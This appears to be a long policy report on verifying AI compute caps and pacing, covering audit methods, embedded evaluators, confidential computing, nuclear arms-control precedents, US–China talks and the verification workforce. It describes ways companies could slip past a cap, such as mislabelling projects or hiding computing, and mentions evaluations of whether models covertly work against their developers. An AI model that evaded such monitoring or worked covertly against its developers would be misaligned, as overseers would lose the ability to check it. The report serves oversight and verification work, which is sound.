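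A broad definition makes relabelling harder, but it also puts some safety research under the cap. A company that could use only 20% of its computing for capabilities might well choose a project that simply made its next model better instead of a safety project with useful side effects. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes, but they also want accounting standards to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. Achieving both aims with a single definition may be difficult.

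Other proposals would restrict different uses of computing. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total R&D computing. The auditor would then only have to separate research from customer service, though the cap would restrict safety research too. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause in which companies have to spend all their computing on inference. In principle, network taps and reruns can already address a similar claim, that computing is used only for inference. The Institute for Progress instead proposes acting only if automated AI research passes a risk threshold, and then encouraging companies to move resources out of specific dangerous activities. That would restrict less research, but an auditor would have to recognise each of those activities in the logs.

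Computing recorded as serving customers can also include AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company's publicly available model might do AI research that the company then uses, or that a company might use a competitor's model for its own research. The second kind of work would look like ordinary customer use in the competitor's records. Auditors might have to compare several companies' records to find it.

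AI can also progress with little training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that rules focused on models become less effective when more progress comes from "non-model gains", meaning improvements that don't depend on a better base model. Better software for letting a model use tools might be an example. Through such gains, a company could make its products considerably more capable while obeying a cap on research computing.

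An auditor could look for such problems by tracking the models themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested the measure as an aid to pacing. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text. If a company claimed to have cut capabilities research by two-thirds but its base models kept improving at the same rate, the auditor would have reason to ask questions. However, a measure of base models would miss most gains that come from outside the model.

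The published sample of 30 projects would help detect only fairly large errors. If the company chooses projects in proportion to their computing and 10% of the supposed non-capabilities work is mislabelled, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.9³⁰). If 2% is mislabelled, the chance is 45%. Readers would also have to recognise from the company's own description that the project was mislabelled.

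### How much computing could escape the cap

Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to get around it. They identify seven types of attack. Five affect whether the database is complete and accurate, and the other two involve computing outside the company and misclassified research. The last two especially worry them because these attacks can happen without anyone explicitly lying. Staff who want their projects to continue may favour the more convenient label.

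With additional auditing measures, Dean and Larsen estimate that the error could be limited to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. It matters a great deal what this is a percentage of. If it means 6% of the reported capabilities figure, a company that reported 20% could really be using 21.2%. If it means six percentage points of total computing, the company could be using

20% + 6% = 26%

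which is 30% more than the cap allows (6 / 20 = 0.3). The same six points would matter more under a stricter cap. A company could exceed a 15% cap by 40%, and a 10% cap, which Lifland uses as an example, by 60%. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, six points would be 60,000 chips, more than three times as many as Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.

A regulator could allow for the error by setting the reported limit at 14% to keep the true figure below 20%. Honest companies would then lose almost a third of their permitted research computing. The estimate of a one-year delay would also be too high if companies under a 15% cap were really using 21%.

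Lifland says an auditor must check that the visible computing follows the claimed split and that no other computing exists. Recomputation could help with the first check by confirming that sampled jobs ran as the logs describe. The second requires an inventory of chips and methods for finding undeclared ones. He argues that almost any pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs both checks, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored computing to break the rule.

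The proposal also relies on the law to discourage lying. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with real liability. They expect a company's chief executive and board to check the figures more carefully if they could face penalties for errors. The threat of penalties would do less to stop executives who were willing to lie, or staff who deceived them.

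### Evaluators inside AI companies

An auditor who doubts that a job was safety research can ask the person who ran it, if the company allows this. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of advanced models that help confirm safety claims. An auditor can learn little from such tests about how a company divides its computing among different uses.

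The companies also had considerable control over the results. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering), but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". The arrangements that followed differ considerably. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives Anthropic's terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes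 an earlier pilot.

| Arrangement in 2026 | People | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | 2 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Broad summary only. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | 6 | Office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
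| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | 6 | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could choose someone else. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

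Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). These exclusions would make an audit of computing harder. Without customer data, an auditor may be unable to tell whether an account is used by a real customer or for the company's own research. If the number of parameters counts as architecture, the auditor also can't use the standard formula to estimate how much computing a training run should have taken.

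OpenAI has agreements with four organisations. Apollo will spend four months assessing whether models might covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. None of these assessments is an audit of how OpenAI uses its computing.

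Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

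Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, a condition that would matter particularly in an audit of computing. If an engineer said that a "safety" project was really capabilities research, Apollo would need other evidence or OpenAI's agreement to report this. If OpenAI declined to confirm something, Apollo could still say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

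Standards may develop as more of these audits take place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels". A shared scale of this kind would make it easier to compare an audit at OpenAI with one at Anthropic. The paper is the founding framework of AVERI, an auditing organisation that Miles Brundage has led since it launched in January 2026.

### Audits that keep the evidence private

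Technical protections could let auditors use evidence that companies will not show to a person. In a confidential audit like those OpenMined described, the company and the auditor might each send encrypted material to a protected computer that releases only the test results.

Hiding the questions from the developer also makes a test harder to game. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind employees who wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by government bodies, which may use classified questions. The secure computation need not take long. It took just over a minute for a confidential biosecurity benchmark that MINT Research also describes.

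Auditors might be able to use the same method on computing records. A company could load its logs and customer transcripts into the protected computer, and the auditor could supply a program that classifies each job. The program would release only the total GPU-hours in each category and the number of doubtful cases. Processing two weeks of records from a large company would take far more work than running a short benchmark. This method also could not detect records the company had left out, so the auditor would still need to compare the records with evidence from the chips or the network.

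### Rival companies and rival states

Rival companies in the same country could use most of these methods, because the same courts can demand documents from them and punish false statements, and they can share an auditor that none of them controls. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial precedent. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and one public report, after each developer had approved which of its secrets METR could disclose. A similar process might let each company see that its competitors were obeying a cap, although an audit would be less convincing if a company could remove evidence of a violation.

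Such audits could be useful even without an international agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and argues that limits on American companies would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, the US could begin by enforcing rules on its own companies.

The disclosures would be much weaker evidence between rival states. A government could order a company to falsify its logs, choose the auditor and protect everyone involved from prosecution. Embedded evaluators from the other country would be hard to accept, since anyone with access to a company's code and staff could be a spy. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that published shares of computing would also reveal too little to rule out covert AI development.

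Confidential audits are more promising for states if they don't depend on attestations. The two states could in principle use a sealed cluster like Cankaya's, where each side has its own computers, to classify a sample of jobs and report how many were capabilities research. The two sides' computers might classify borderline jobs differently even if neither side was cheating, and no court could settle the dispute. The states would therefore need a definition of capabilities research precise enough for both sides' computers to apply in the same way.

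## What arms control shows, and whether better tools would lead to agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades working out how to check each other's nuclear weapons without giving away how the weapons worked. Several of their methods resemble ones now proposed for AI. Their record also bears on whether governments would sign an AI agreement if the tools to verify it existed.

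### The 1963 test-ban talks

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell the shaking from an underground explosion from that of an earthquake, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a website about defence and security. Inspectors could settle doubtful cases by visiting the site, but a visit also gave them a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven.

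Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Suppose 70 doubtful signals came from Soviet territory each year and the inspectors picked among them at random. Three inspections would have a 4% chance of finding a single secret test, and seven would have a 10% chance. With five secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would rise to 20% and 42%. The American number, seven, was considerably better against repeated cheating, but neither was likely to catch a single test.

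The two sides never agreed on a number, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed in August 1963 left underground tests legal and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor from outside the other's territory. States did not finish negotiating a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has not entered into force. Poor verification tools did not prevent an agreement in 1963, but they helped to limit what it covered.

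### Telling one missile from another

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave inspectors much more access. It banned a whole class of missiles, including the Soviet SS-20, but let the Soviet Union keep a longer-range missile, the SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the two had an identical first stage. The Soviet Union could therefore have hidden SS-20 production in a factory that made SS-25s.

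American inspectors watched the gates of the SS-25 factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's site. The inspectors stayed out of the production halls, which protected manufacturing secrets. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to stop at the gate so they could measure its cargo.

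The inspectors could also have up to eight missile canisters opened each year. By itself, this would have been a weak check. If a factory shipped 80 missiles in a year and four were banned ones, opening eight at random would have had only a 35% chance of finding a banned one. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine that showed enough of the missile inside a closed canister to identify its type. The machine was not in use until 1990, almost two years after the treaty took effect, partly because the two sides had to agree on how to use it.

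Inspectors used a radiation detector on missiles that had already left the factory. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Warheads give off neutrons that pass through a missile's canister, so inspectors could measure them from outside and compare the pattern with readings from known missiles. The detector did not record gamma-ray energies, which might have revealed how the warheads were built. Specialists from both countries took the reference readings together after the treaty took effect.

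### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, largely because of doubts about verification. American scientists knew how strong a seismic signal a 150-kiloton explosion produced in Nevada, but an equally large explosion at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, produced a stronger one because seismic waves travel differently through the rock there. A legal Soviet test could therefore look like a violation unless they corrected for the difference.

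The American government wanted to measure explosions from close by with a method called CORRTEX, which used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and an instrument tracks how quickly the cable gets shorter, which shows how powerful the explosion is. A cable so near a bomb could also pick up signals that reveal its design, so the rules the two sides eventually agreed on let the host country fit a device to block those signals.

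In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Both sides could then compare the cable's measurements with seismic readings from the same explosions. They signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, had developed CORRTEX in the 1970s, and President Reagan invited Soviet scientists to look at it in 1986, so much of the delay was political. But once the two governments wanted the treaty to work, a shared experiment gave them results that neither had to take on trust. For AI, each country might run a known training job in its own data centre while the other's instruments recorded it. This would also help with the reference recordings that Kimpson's power monitor depends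 on, since both sides would have watched the chips do the same declared work.

### What inspectors learn besides the answer

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to feel reassured can also expose weaknesses in its rival's defences. On this view, each side has a minimum amount of access it needs before it will believe the other, and a maximum it will allow. A deal is possible only if each side's minimum is below the other's maximum. The neutron detector helped because it let the Soviet Union give the same assurance while revealing less.

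The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building. War on the Rocks describes how Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and have few civilian uses. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, though disputes over export controls and defensive research also contributed.

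Large AI data centres are as conspicuous as missile silos, but the same chips may serve customers, a research team and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also find out how quickly the state can bring more chips into use, or which sites are used for military work.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that software can protect confidential information better than human inspectors can. Inspectors remember whatever they see, but both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it will release only the agreed result. He thinks current confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on it for state secrets if the United States or China made a serious effort to break it.

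Even a narrow result can reveal more than the parties intended. Suppose a system reports only the share of a country's declared chips that is busy each day. If that share jumps from 40% to 90% and stays there for three months, the other side can guess that a large training run has started. The War on the Rocks article warns that AI will make such guesses more accurate by combining compliance data with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. Better analysis therefore makes cheating easier to detect but honest participation riskier, so a state may allow less monitoring when monitoring improves.

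Stored data make this harder to manage. In Cankaya's design, the verifier can recheck old records with better software, which helps it catch cheats. That would also worry an honest prover, who can't know what future inspectors might work out from the records. The risk is smaller in his design because the prover keeps the underlying data. The article proposes letting the inspected party check what the other side collected, kept and passed on, but it concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a state that tried to get around it.

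### How much verification treaties contain

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure whether states verify more thoroughly when the weapons are more dangerous. They worked at an event in April 2026 that gave researchers two days with arms control data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- how many verification mechanisms the agreement has
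- how deep the inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- what the agreement says about each country's own means of monitoring, such as satellites
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access counted most towards the total. Some of the results are in the following table.

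| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation explains the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The highest scores went mainly to agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. The two sides had similar reasons to demand strict checks and a similar ability to insist on them. Agreements among many countries had weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons.

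The scores are only a rough guide, because they depend on the weights the researchers chose and describe what a treaty provides for, which may differ from how well it worked. The Biological Weapons Convention scores slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, even though the Antarctic Treaty lets its members' observers enter any station at any time. A gap of a point or two therefore means little, but the gap between the US–Soviet treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention is large enough to take seriously.

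If the pattern holds for AI, an agreement between the United States and China could have stricter checks than a global one, but only if the two countries were fairly evenly matched and both wanted the checks. Wan and colleagues expect AI rules to rely at first on reporting requirements and on inspections triggered by particular events, because deep access to systems and training data is harder to justify and carry out.

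### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Chips are the part of AI most like missiles, because a verifier can count them and each chip can be in only one place at a time. A network tap works somewhat like the gate at Votkinsk, since it lets a verifier check what leaves a site without entering the rooms where the work happens.

The comparison is much weaker for models. A state that wanted to cheat on a missile treaty had to move each large missile out through a factory gate, whereas a trained model can be sent over a cable and run in a hundred places the next day. The destruction of a model is also hard to verify. Inspectors under the INF Treaty watched crews burn, crush or blow up missiles, which could not be used again. If a state deletes a model's weights in front of inspectors, it may still have a copy elsewhere. An agreement that prevents a model from being trained is therefore easier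 to verify than one that requires a state to give up a model it already has.

Help Net Security points out that a model's weights and code give no outward sign of how it will behave, for example whether a military model would obey an order not to launch a missile. A model has no equivalent of the neutrons that inspectors can detect from a warhead. Chips do give off physical signals of what they are doing, such as the rise and fall in power during training, but the party being inspected can disguise these more easily than a missile designer could have hidden two warheads. Power readings also can't show what the training is for.

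Rules for AI are also harder to write. Everyone could agree on what an SS-20 missile was because it had a known length, diameter and number of warheads, but "capabilities research" can't be defined by measurements like these. Limits on computing are numerical, but they restrict less as algorithms improve, whereas the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests set in 1974 still allowed the same size of explosion in 1990. An AI treaty would therefore need a procedure for revising its numbers, perhaps every year, and each revision would reopen the negotiation.

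Ownership is another difference. Governments controlled the missiles and test sites and could decide what to show, whereas private companies own most of the leading American AI data centres and have secrets to protect from each other as well as from China. *War on the Rocks* adds that other countries hosting chips or cloud services would also have to cooperate, which would make a two-country agreement more like the multilateral kind that scored poorly in Uppsala.

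### Would ready tools lead to an agreement?

A common argument against one country slowing its AI development is that its rivals would carry on. In May 2025, an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. Advocates of verification want to remove this objection by giving each government a reliable way to check on the other.

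Harack thinks states would have more reason to keep the peace if they could show, for example, that their civilian computers were not doing military work. He also thinks companies would have commercial reasons to want the technology, since one system could show that they were following company standards, national laws and treaties. Amodo, too, wants the tools to be ready before governments choose a plan.

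The Institute for Progress makes a more cautious case in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. Verification is one of seven areas where the institute wants the United States to prepare for AI that automates AI research. It chose policies that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appeared. Fist and colleagues are not certain that deliberately slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want verification technology developed so that parties who distrust each other could make an agreement if they needed one.

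Doubters think governments lack the will more than the means. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The *War on the Rocks* article explains one reason, using the example of a modest agreement in which each side would declare large training runs in advance and otherwise develop AI as it liked. Both sides might accept this if they expected any lead to be temporary, because each would gain some warning of what the other was doing. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would gain very little in return for giving the other side that warning.

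The article also predicts that opponents within each country will exploit any doubt the monitoring leaves. If a system could detect 95% of large violations, a politician who disliked the agreement could point to the other 5% and demand more inspections. The other state might refuse them because they would expose too much. Better tools would reduce the doubt, but the demand for certainty might also grow.

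About 40 researchers and representatives of companies and nonprofits discussed verification at a workshop in Berkeley initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that they mostly agreed on what a first system should look like, but reached no clear consensus on how much a proven system would change leaders' decisions. Those who expected a large effect argued that fear of a rival is the main justification for racing ahead, and that verification addresses this fear directly. Others replied that governments currently seem to think the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks, and that a new way of checking a rival would not change this by itself.

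The nuclear cases give some support to both sides. CORRTEX existed for years before it helped to bring a treaty into force, so a working tool isn't enough to produce an agreement. The 1963 talks suggest that a lack of tools can still narrow an agreement when leaders want one. *Help Net Security* goes too far in concluding that verification must work before any agreement can rest on it, since the INF Treaty took effect while its X-ray machine was unfinished. But the inspectors at Votkinsk had other ways to examine missiles in the meantime, and two years was a short time in the life of a missile programme, whereas it can separate several generations of AI models. Cankaya similarly argues that research done in advance could matter a great deal if leaders suddenly decided that AI was extremely dangerous and had little time to act.

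### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Pressure for some limit grew during 2026. In July, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling on governments to pace the development of the most advanced AI. The letter prompted the Institute for Progress to write its recommendations. By December, the US and Chinese governments were talking to each other about AI, but their public statements did not mention verifying each other's training or data centres.

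The first official exchange took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The American one uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026".

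It is unclear whether that exchange took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese news site, said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent says they agreed there that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. The written statements from the meeting did not include this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said it was good to have at least minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

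The American position makes binding checks unlikely. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology needed watching. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. They could do this without inspections, since each would only describe its own methods. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres.

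Beijing has asked for more detailed arrangements, though not for checks on training. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, suggests three topics for the November talks: how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. It also calls for consequences for a government that fails to report an incident.

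A reporting channel could create a need for verification. The Straits Times cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would convince the other that AI agents breaking into its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. Over the phone, a government could only deny it. The explanation would be easier to believe if the country where the agents ran could produce logs that matched hashes from before the incident and let the other side rerun part of the work. Governments might find this a more acceptable first use of the tools than checking a limit on training, because it would be needed only after an incident, when both sides would want to avoid a conflict.

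### Surveillance and the concentration of power

Some people object to chip monitoring because it might be too effective. When the AI Futures Project published Plan A, several critics said that tracking every AI chip would amount to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Others worry about who would control the equipment, especially if it could also shut chips down.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the plan with how the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and the pharmacies that buy from them have to register and accept inspections. Patients and doctors put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but the rules have not turned the country into a police state. Alexander thinks AI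 chips would be easier to regulate, because fewer factories make them and larger companies own them.

Alexander guesses that the rules would make AI chips a few percent more expensive. He says the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, so a 5% increase would disappear in about seven weeks. Phones and laptops would be exempt. Training one leading model on them would take about 5–10% of all the phones and laptops in the world, which nobody could organise in secret. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, one option under Plan A would be to limit it or redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. After 2030, the plan would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download. Alexander accepts that this would be a real loss of freedom.

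His comparison is convincing for rules that only count and locate chips, but less so for checks on how people use AI, which may involve reading what users write. In Cankaya's design, inspector agents would read a random sample of users' requests to look for forbidden purposes. At 300 checks a day in a fleet that handles 17 billion requests, almost nobody would ever have a conversation read. But at the 51 million checks a day needed to limit violations to 1,000 requests, someone who sent ten requests a day would have one read about every 33 days. The sealed cluster is supposed to release only a verdict, so users' privacy would depend on the cluster's security and on the parties not quietly widening the definition of a violation.

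Governments could also use the tools against each other's citizens or their own. Cankaya hopes verification could help prevent such abuse, for example by showing that a data centre is not identifying protesters. That would work only if a verifier wanted to check for this and the government allowed it. An authoritarian state would have little reason to agree, and might instead use the records to find its critics.

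The power to switch off chips could also be misused. Under Plan A, either the United States or China could eventually halt work in the covered data centres. If those included sites in other countries, the two governments would control computers that hospitals, banks and other governments relied on. The joint approval that Baker and colleagues suggest in their RAND paper would make it harder for one government to misuse a shutdown. It would also let one party block a shutdown after a real violation, so the parties would have to decide how many approvals to require and whether the accused state gets a vote. Fist and colleagues reject any new regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. A verification system that only large firms could afford might fail that test even if it had no off switch.

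## The people, the money and the pilot systems

Governments will face these questions only if someone finishes building the equipment, and few people are working on it. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, an August article in TIME (Perrigo, 2026), described them as "a small group of engineers". Attendance at two workshops gives a rough idea of the group's size.

### How many people work on verification

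The Future of Life Institute initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley that had about 40 participants. It probably took place between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and Cankaya calls it the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop on 17 May 2026.

Adding these figures would overstate the number of people who work on verification full time, partly because some people probably attended both events. AViD also took place alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a large academic conference, so people from neighbouring fields could easily join for a day. *AViD Workshop 2026* names 11 people who gave talks or presented ideas, from nine organisations, several of which mainly do other things. Flashbots, for example, develops technology for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and OpenMined builds privacy tools for many kinds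 of data.

The same few people also appear repeatedly in the research. Baker co-wrote RAND's survey and two of the studies on power readings, and proposed using memory challenges at AViD. Kulp co-wrote the same survey and one of the studies on recognising training from a chip's power draw. Cankaya wrote or co-wrote the most detailed design, the paper on exact reruns and two papers on network taps.

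If nobody attended both workshops and a third of the participants worked on verification full time, that would be about 47 people. The one-third share is a guess, and the total leaves out anyone who attended neither workshop. Staff numbers at the main organisations would not give the total either, since RAND, MIRI and Oxford all employ people who work on other subjects.

Many more people want the tools than are building them. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI. It had about 28 times as many signatories as the Berkeley workshop had participants. Some signatories probably have skills that verification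 needs, since AI companies employ the people who run the inference software that a verifier would have to reproduce.

### The skills the field lacks

According to Cankaya, a shortage of talent and funding limits the field, and one person with the right skills can still make a noticeable difference. Most of the specialists he wants are engineers. Work on network taps requires people who understand data centre networks and can program FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. Experts in silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data between chips, could help with taps for the fastest cables. He also lists analog engineers, cryptographers, formal verification researchers and people who run large AI systems.

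Cankaya's list also includes hardware specialists from high-frequency trading. Trading firms build equipment that handles network traffic in well under a millionth of a second, and a tap similarly has to keep up with everything on the cable. He would also like independent hackers who enjoy breaking things. Many of these people could earn more at an AI company, a chipmaker or a trading firm, so the field may struggle to recruit them without larger budgets.

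The field also lacks people who can turn a prototype into a product. With pods of 200 chips, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need at least 500 taps, and an agreement might cover dozens of such sites. Cankaya therefore wants salespeople, investors and established manufacturers to prepare the supply chain in advance. The first customers could be companies that want to prove which model they are running. Sales to them could pay for some of the development, though a product that satisfies a business customer may not withstand a state's hackers.

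He calls verification an orphaned problem, one that many influential people have noticed but nobody has taken charge of. Programme managers could help by coordinating teams whose components depend on each other, such as those working on taps and reruns.

### Who would build China's half

The Berkeley participants thought that mainland China had a small but growing AI safety community and "essentially" nobody working on verification for treaties. They also noticed that China's leading AI companies mostly did not express serious concern about the risks. They were unsure whether the companies were unconcerned or just being careful in public. These were impressions from a workshop, and the participants may not have known about research inside the Chinese government.

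At Davos in January 2025, Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that disorderly competition over AI could turn into a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

A shortage of Chinese specialists would be a practical problem for the designs that researchers now favour. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers, so China would have to build its half of the verification cluster and check the shared parts for sabotage. If Chinese engineers started learning how to do this only after the two governments had reached an agreement, they could considerably delay putting it into effect or advise their government to reject equipment they did not understand.

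Workshop participants discussed when and how to involve Chinese researchers. Close cooperation could be difficult while the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. Publishing designs openly is easier, because Chinese engineers can study them and look for faults without joining a project. But they would need hardware to test the designs on, and eventually the two countries' equipment would have to work together.

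### Where the money comes from

The organisers of AViD listed several sources of support for newcomers in mid-2026:

| Source | Support | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AViD's organisers | Quick research grants | 8 June |
| Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker | An incubator for people who want to start an organisation or join one | 16 June |
| Cambridge AI Safety Hub | A week-long hackathon, with a chance to pitch to funders and employers | 7 June |
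| Institute for Progress | $10,000 for each winning proposal, publication, and help finding funding and a team | None listed |

Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were also hiring people to build prototypes.

This support mainly helps to bring people in and start projects. If an experienced engineer costs an employer $250,000 a year, $10,000 pays for about two weeks of work. At roughly $30,000 per chip, a rack of 32 H200s would cost nearly $1 million, not including taps or a verification cluster. The Institute for Progress also offers to help its winners find further funding, which could be worth much more to them than the prize.

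Governments could pay for larger projects. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* takes two nuclear programmes as models, the Joint Verification Experiment and Project Vela. In Project Vela, an American defence research agency developed ways to detect nuclear tests. Fist and colleagues warn that their preferred way of pacing AI would be impossible without preparation. At least one government already pays for some of the work by funding the red team at Lucid's test site.

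### Amodo's rack of H200s

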